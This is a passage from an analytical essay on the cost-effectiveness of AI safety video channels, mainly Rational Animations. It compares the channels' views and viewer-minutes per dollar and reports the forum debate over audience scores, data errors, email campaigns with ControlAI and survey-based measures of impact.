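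### The channel's result

Michael Dickens, a commenter on the EA Forum, recalculated the ranking using views per dollar instead of minutes. The first column below shows his figures. The second column is approximate because it is worked back from scores in which Dickens combined views and minutes. Its scale is set by Abramovitch's estimate of 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million on Miles's channel.

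| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context, by 80,000 Hours | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species | 35 | 330 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 230 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 160 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 130 |
| The Inside View, by Michaël Trazzi | 7 | 55 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 28 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 18 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |

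The ranking's estimate for Rational Animations must have been based on roughly 23 million views of videos averaging 16 minutes, with viewers watching a third of each video. That gives about 120 million viewer-minutes for $4.4 million, or 28 per dollar. An average of 16 minutes seems long for a channel with so many Shorts, so the estimate may be too high.

As Abramovitch pointed out, Rational Animations ranked eighth with or without the quality scores, so they did not cause its low rank. They did put it well behind Miles, whose channel had almost the same viewing time per dollar. Miles scored 12 for audience and 1 for fidelity, for which his videos were the standard, while Rational Animations scored 4 for audience and no more than 0.5 for fidelity. Even with full marks for alignment, Rational Animations would have had at most about 56 QAVM per dollar, compared with about 380 for Miles.

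If the channel's audience were as valuable as Miles's, its score would triple to about 170, which might move it up the adjusted ranking but would still be less than half of Miles's score. Its 28 viewer-minutes per dollar would not change. The 33% assumption doesn't explain much of the shortfall either. Even if every viewer had watched every video to the end, the channel would have had about 85 viewer-minutes per dollar and come sixth.

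Abramovitch's own explanation was that Rational Animations spends "a boatload of money", more than all the others combined. Another commenter, Nick Laing, loves the videos and shows them to friends, but he was "gobsmacked" by the total. He said he would rather fund 80,000 Hours if it could keep making videos even a tenth as good as its first for about $100,000 each.

Rational Animations ranked low on this list, but it could still be a cheap way to get attention. Abramovitch estimated that a dollar buys about 8 viewer-minutes through YouTube ads or a Super Bowl advertisement, and 10 through paying people the world's average wage to watch. Rational Animations got about three times as much per dollar, and the advertising figures don't include the cost of making the ads. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar for AI safety video in general,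 so the channel was well below the average for its field.

### Who is watching

Trazzi thought a threefold difference in audience scores was too large. He argued that Miles comes to mind first because Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who show their faces. Laing also thought Abramovitch had probably underrated Rational Animations and overrated Miles.

Abramovitch replied that if anything he had scored Miles too low. He had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Four of the people he asked were acquaintances in AI safety whom he had messaged, and he had met the rest at Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday.

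The three careers are the best evidence offered in the discussion, and they suggest that some of Miles's viewers are unusually valuable. But the poll can't show what the average viewer of either channel is like. It started with people who were already in an AI safety social scene, and Rational Animations, which began in 2021, has had less time than Miles to bring people there. Miles also narrates Rational Animations, so some of his reputation may come from its videos.

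Rational Animations' score of 4 looks low by one standard that Abramovitch and Chen considered, income relative to the world average, which would give the average American a 7. They decided against using income, partly because they would rather reach a poor computer science student than a property developer. Rational Animations would presumably do well by that reasoning too, since its viewers choose to watch long explanations of AI in English.

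### Errors in the data

Several creators found mistakes in the figures for their own work. Trazzi said the table understated the viewing time of his TikTok clips about tenfold. He also noticed that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to the institute's whole channel, including popular short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about a million views. Abramovitch agreed that the podcast figure was very uncertain, but he refused to change Trazzi's costs. Trazzi wanted to count only the four weeks that a grant had covered. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work so that creators could not improve their scores by going unpaid for a while.

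Miles offered the largest correction. His channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes, about 50% more than the estimate. He had also made many AI videos for Computerphile, a computer science channel, which added an estimated 97.3 million minutes. He thought he had received about $300,000 in total, while Abramovitch had assumed $1 million. Together these changes would raise his result to about 480 viewer-minutes per dollar and put him first. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Even with the $1 million figure, the extra viewing would lift Miles to about the middle of the table.

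An estimate that can be wrong by a factor of 15 is a poor basis for choosing between channels with similar scores. But Rational Animations' position is more certain than most, because the channel supplied its own cost and the view counts are public. If the 33% assumption understated its viewing time by as much as it understated Miles's, the true figure would be about 41 viewer-minutes per dollar, still lower than The Inside View's. Trazzi's corrections would move his TikTok clips above Rational Animations and might move the podcast below it, which would put Rational Animations eighth or ninth.

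### The first minute and the hundredth

Abramovitch counted minutes watched, which treats someone's hundredth minute of AI safety video as worth the same as their first. Dickens thought the hundredth "probably matters far less", so he tried views per dollar. Rational Animations came ninth out of ten on that measure, and ninth on two others that combined views and minutes.

Abramovitch thought that each extra minute watched is worth only slightly less than the one before. He asked when anyone had last acted because of a video less than a minute long, and noted that people often take one to three years of contact with EA ideas before making a major career change. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, added that sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones, presumably because short videos sell less. Matt Brooks, another commenter, replied that almost nobody acts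 on a video of any length. He thought that a short video is useful because YouTube or TikTok will then show the viewer more on the same subject.

A pilot experiment by Noah Wilson gives some support to Dickens's side. Participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards 79% said they were more concerned and 21% said they were much more concerned. The first few minutes can therefore have a large effect, at least on what people say straight afterwards. Shlegeris's case for funding the channel in 2021 had relied partly on the opposite idea, that a sixth hour of material might get people more involved. Both could be right, since becoming worried and changing careers are very different steps, but Rational Animations does badly whichever one a funder prefers.

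### Old videos and future views

The script counted every video on a channel. For Rational Animations, that includes Writer's old Conway video, which accounted for nearly a quarter of the views and cost the funders nothing. Without it, the channel had about four views per dollar instead of five. The count also includes videos on subjects other than AI safety, which made up 10 of the 22 the team posted between July 2023 and July 2025. Removing their views and costs might not change the ratio much. But a funder who cares only about AI risk, and whose grant paid for all 22, should count the full cost and only the views of the AI safety videos.

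Abramovitch was stricter with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster with many powerful listeners. He excluded Patel because very few of Patel's videos were about AI safety, although Chen wanted to include him. Jamie Harris suggested including Patel and using the quality scores to adjust for his off-topic videos. This would also have worked for Rational Animations' videos on other subjects.

Another complaint was that the ranking ignored viewing after September 2025. A commenter called Lucia pointed out that people keep watching a successful video for years at almost no further cost, and proposed measuring how quickly its views decline. Liron, the host of Doom Debates, also wanted credit for future growth. Abramovitch refused to give any, because every creator would argue that their own channel was about to grow quickly, but he thought funders should look at growth rates.

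Counting later views would improve Rational Animations' result slightly. By August 2026 the channel had 34.2 million views, or about eight for each dollar of spending it had reported by September 2025. That ratio is too favourable, because the team kept spending after that date and some of the views were of new videos. Even so, it would only match The AI Risk Network's 2025 figure.

Abramovitch also acknowledged that he had measured average cost, whereas a funder deciding on a new grant needs to know what an additional dollar would do. It could do more than the average dollar did, because the channel has already trained a team and built an audience, but the available figures suggest that it would do less. Dividing the total cost by the 46 videos on the channel in April 2025 gives about $95,000 per video. A typical recent video has about 244,000 views, which at that cost is between two and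 three views per dollar, plus any views it gains later. But the 2025 collaboration with ControlAI had 1.4 million views by September 2025, or about 15 per dollar if it also cost $95,000.

### Counting emails

A commenter called lilly objected that viewer-minutes matter only if they lead to something else, such as donations or new careers. Lilly compared counting them to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch largely agreed, writing in the comments that a funder is really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government.

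*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) argued that if the aim was action, the best creator was Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel missing from the ranking. In May 2025 the channel published "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which shows viewers how to email their political representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations' collaboration with ControlAI came out the same month and had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it led to many fewer emails. If it led to fewer than 2,000, the rate was below one for every 700 views.

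Trazzi attributed the difference to the request. Siliconversations' whole video was about sending the email, while Rational Animations spent most of its video explaining the risk. Rational Animations also made a different request, inviting viewers to join ControlAI. Someone who joined ControlAI's mailing list without writing to a politician did what the video asked, but wouldn't appear in a count of emails.

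ControlAI could settle this by publishing the results of each collaboration, but it has published only totals. On its page about its US work, it reports that it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It also gave some viewing figures to The Philadelphia Inquirer, whose *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration in 2025 had 1.6 million. The newspaper did not name the collaboration, but the date and number fit the Rational Animations video. If so, that video had about 200 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel combined.

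It is also unclear how much effect an email has. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, is the closest thing to a 2026 evaluation. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on the draft. They found that 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement on AI by May 2026, mostly through meetings with its staff. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which they estimate brought in only five to ten of the signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At the British rate, the Siliconversations video would have won one or two supporters. The emails might still have made some politicians more willing to take a meeting. Lgonza and the co-author planned to look at ControlAI's work with content creators later.

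To build action into the ranking, Trazzi proposed replacing minutes with the number of successful requests per view:

Quality-adjusted views = views × audience × fidelity × alignment × actions per view

He then added two more scores, for how neglected a type of video is and how original it is. The originality score would count against Rational Animations when it adapts well-known essays. The first formula also gives zero to any video without a call to action, so *That Alien Message* would score zero even if it led a viewer to become a researcher. Trazzi saw this problem and said his measure might be short-sighted. He preferred to compare creators only with others doing the same job, such as introducing beginners to the subject or keeping researchers informed.

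### Surveys of minds and careers

Another way to measure a video's effect is to survey people before and after they watch it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, has done this with articles and some YouTube videos. Its founder, Otto, described the method in reply to Abramovitch and Austin. The surveys measure a "conversion rate", the share of people who change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. The average was 22%, counting only changes that persisted.

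Otto multiplied rates like this by the estimated number of readers and concluded that the organisation had changed 1.8 million minds. That total is much less reliable than the 22%, because it depends mostly on newspapers' circulation figures, which Otto admitted might be too high, and because people skimming a newspaper probably pay less attention than survey participants.

Rational Animations is not known to have run a similar survey, though one would suit it well. Because its viewers choose to watch, the team would need to recruit people who had never seen the channel, show half of them a video about AI and the other half something else, and ask both groups the same questions a few weeks later. This would cost very little compared with $4.4 million.

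Career changes are harder to trace because they are rare and slow. Rational Animations does not seem to appear in any public survey as a route into AI safety work. In Abramovitch's poll, the most popular answers after Miles were Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context, whose first major video had come out only about two months earlier.
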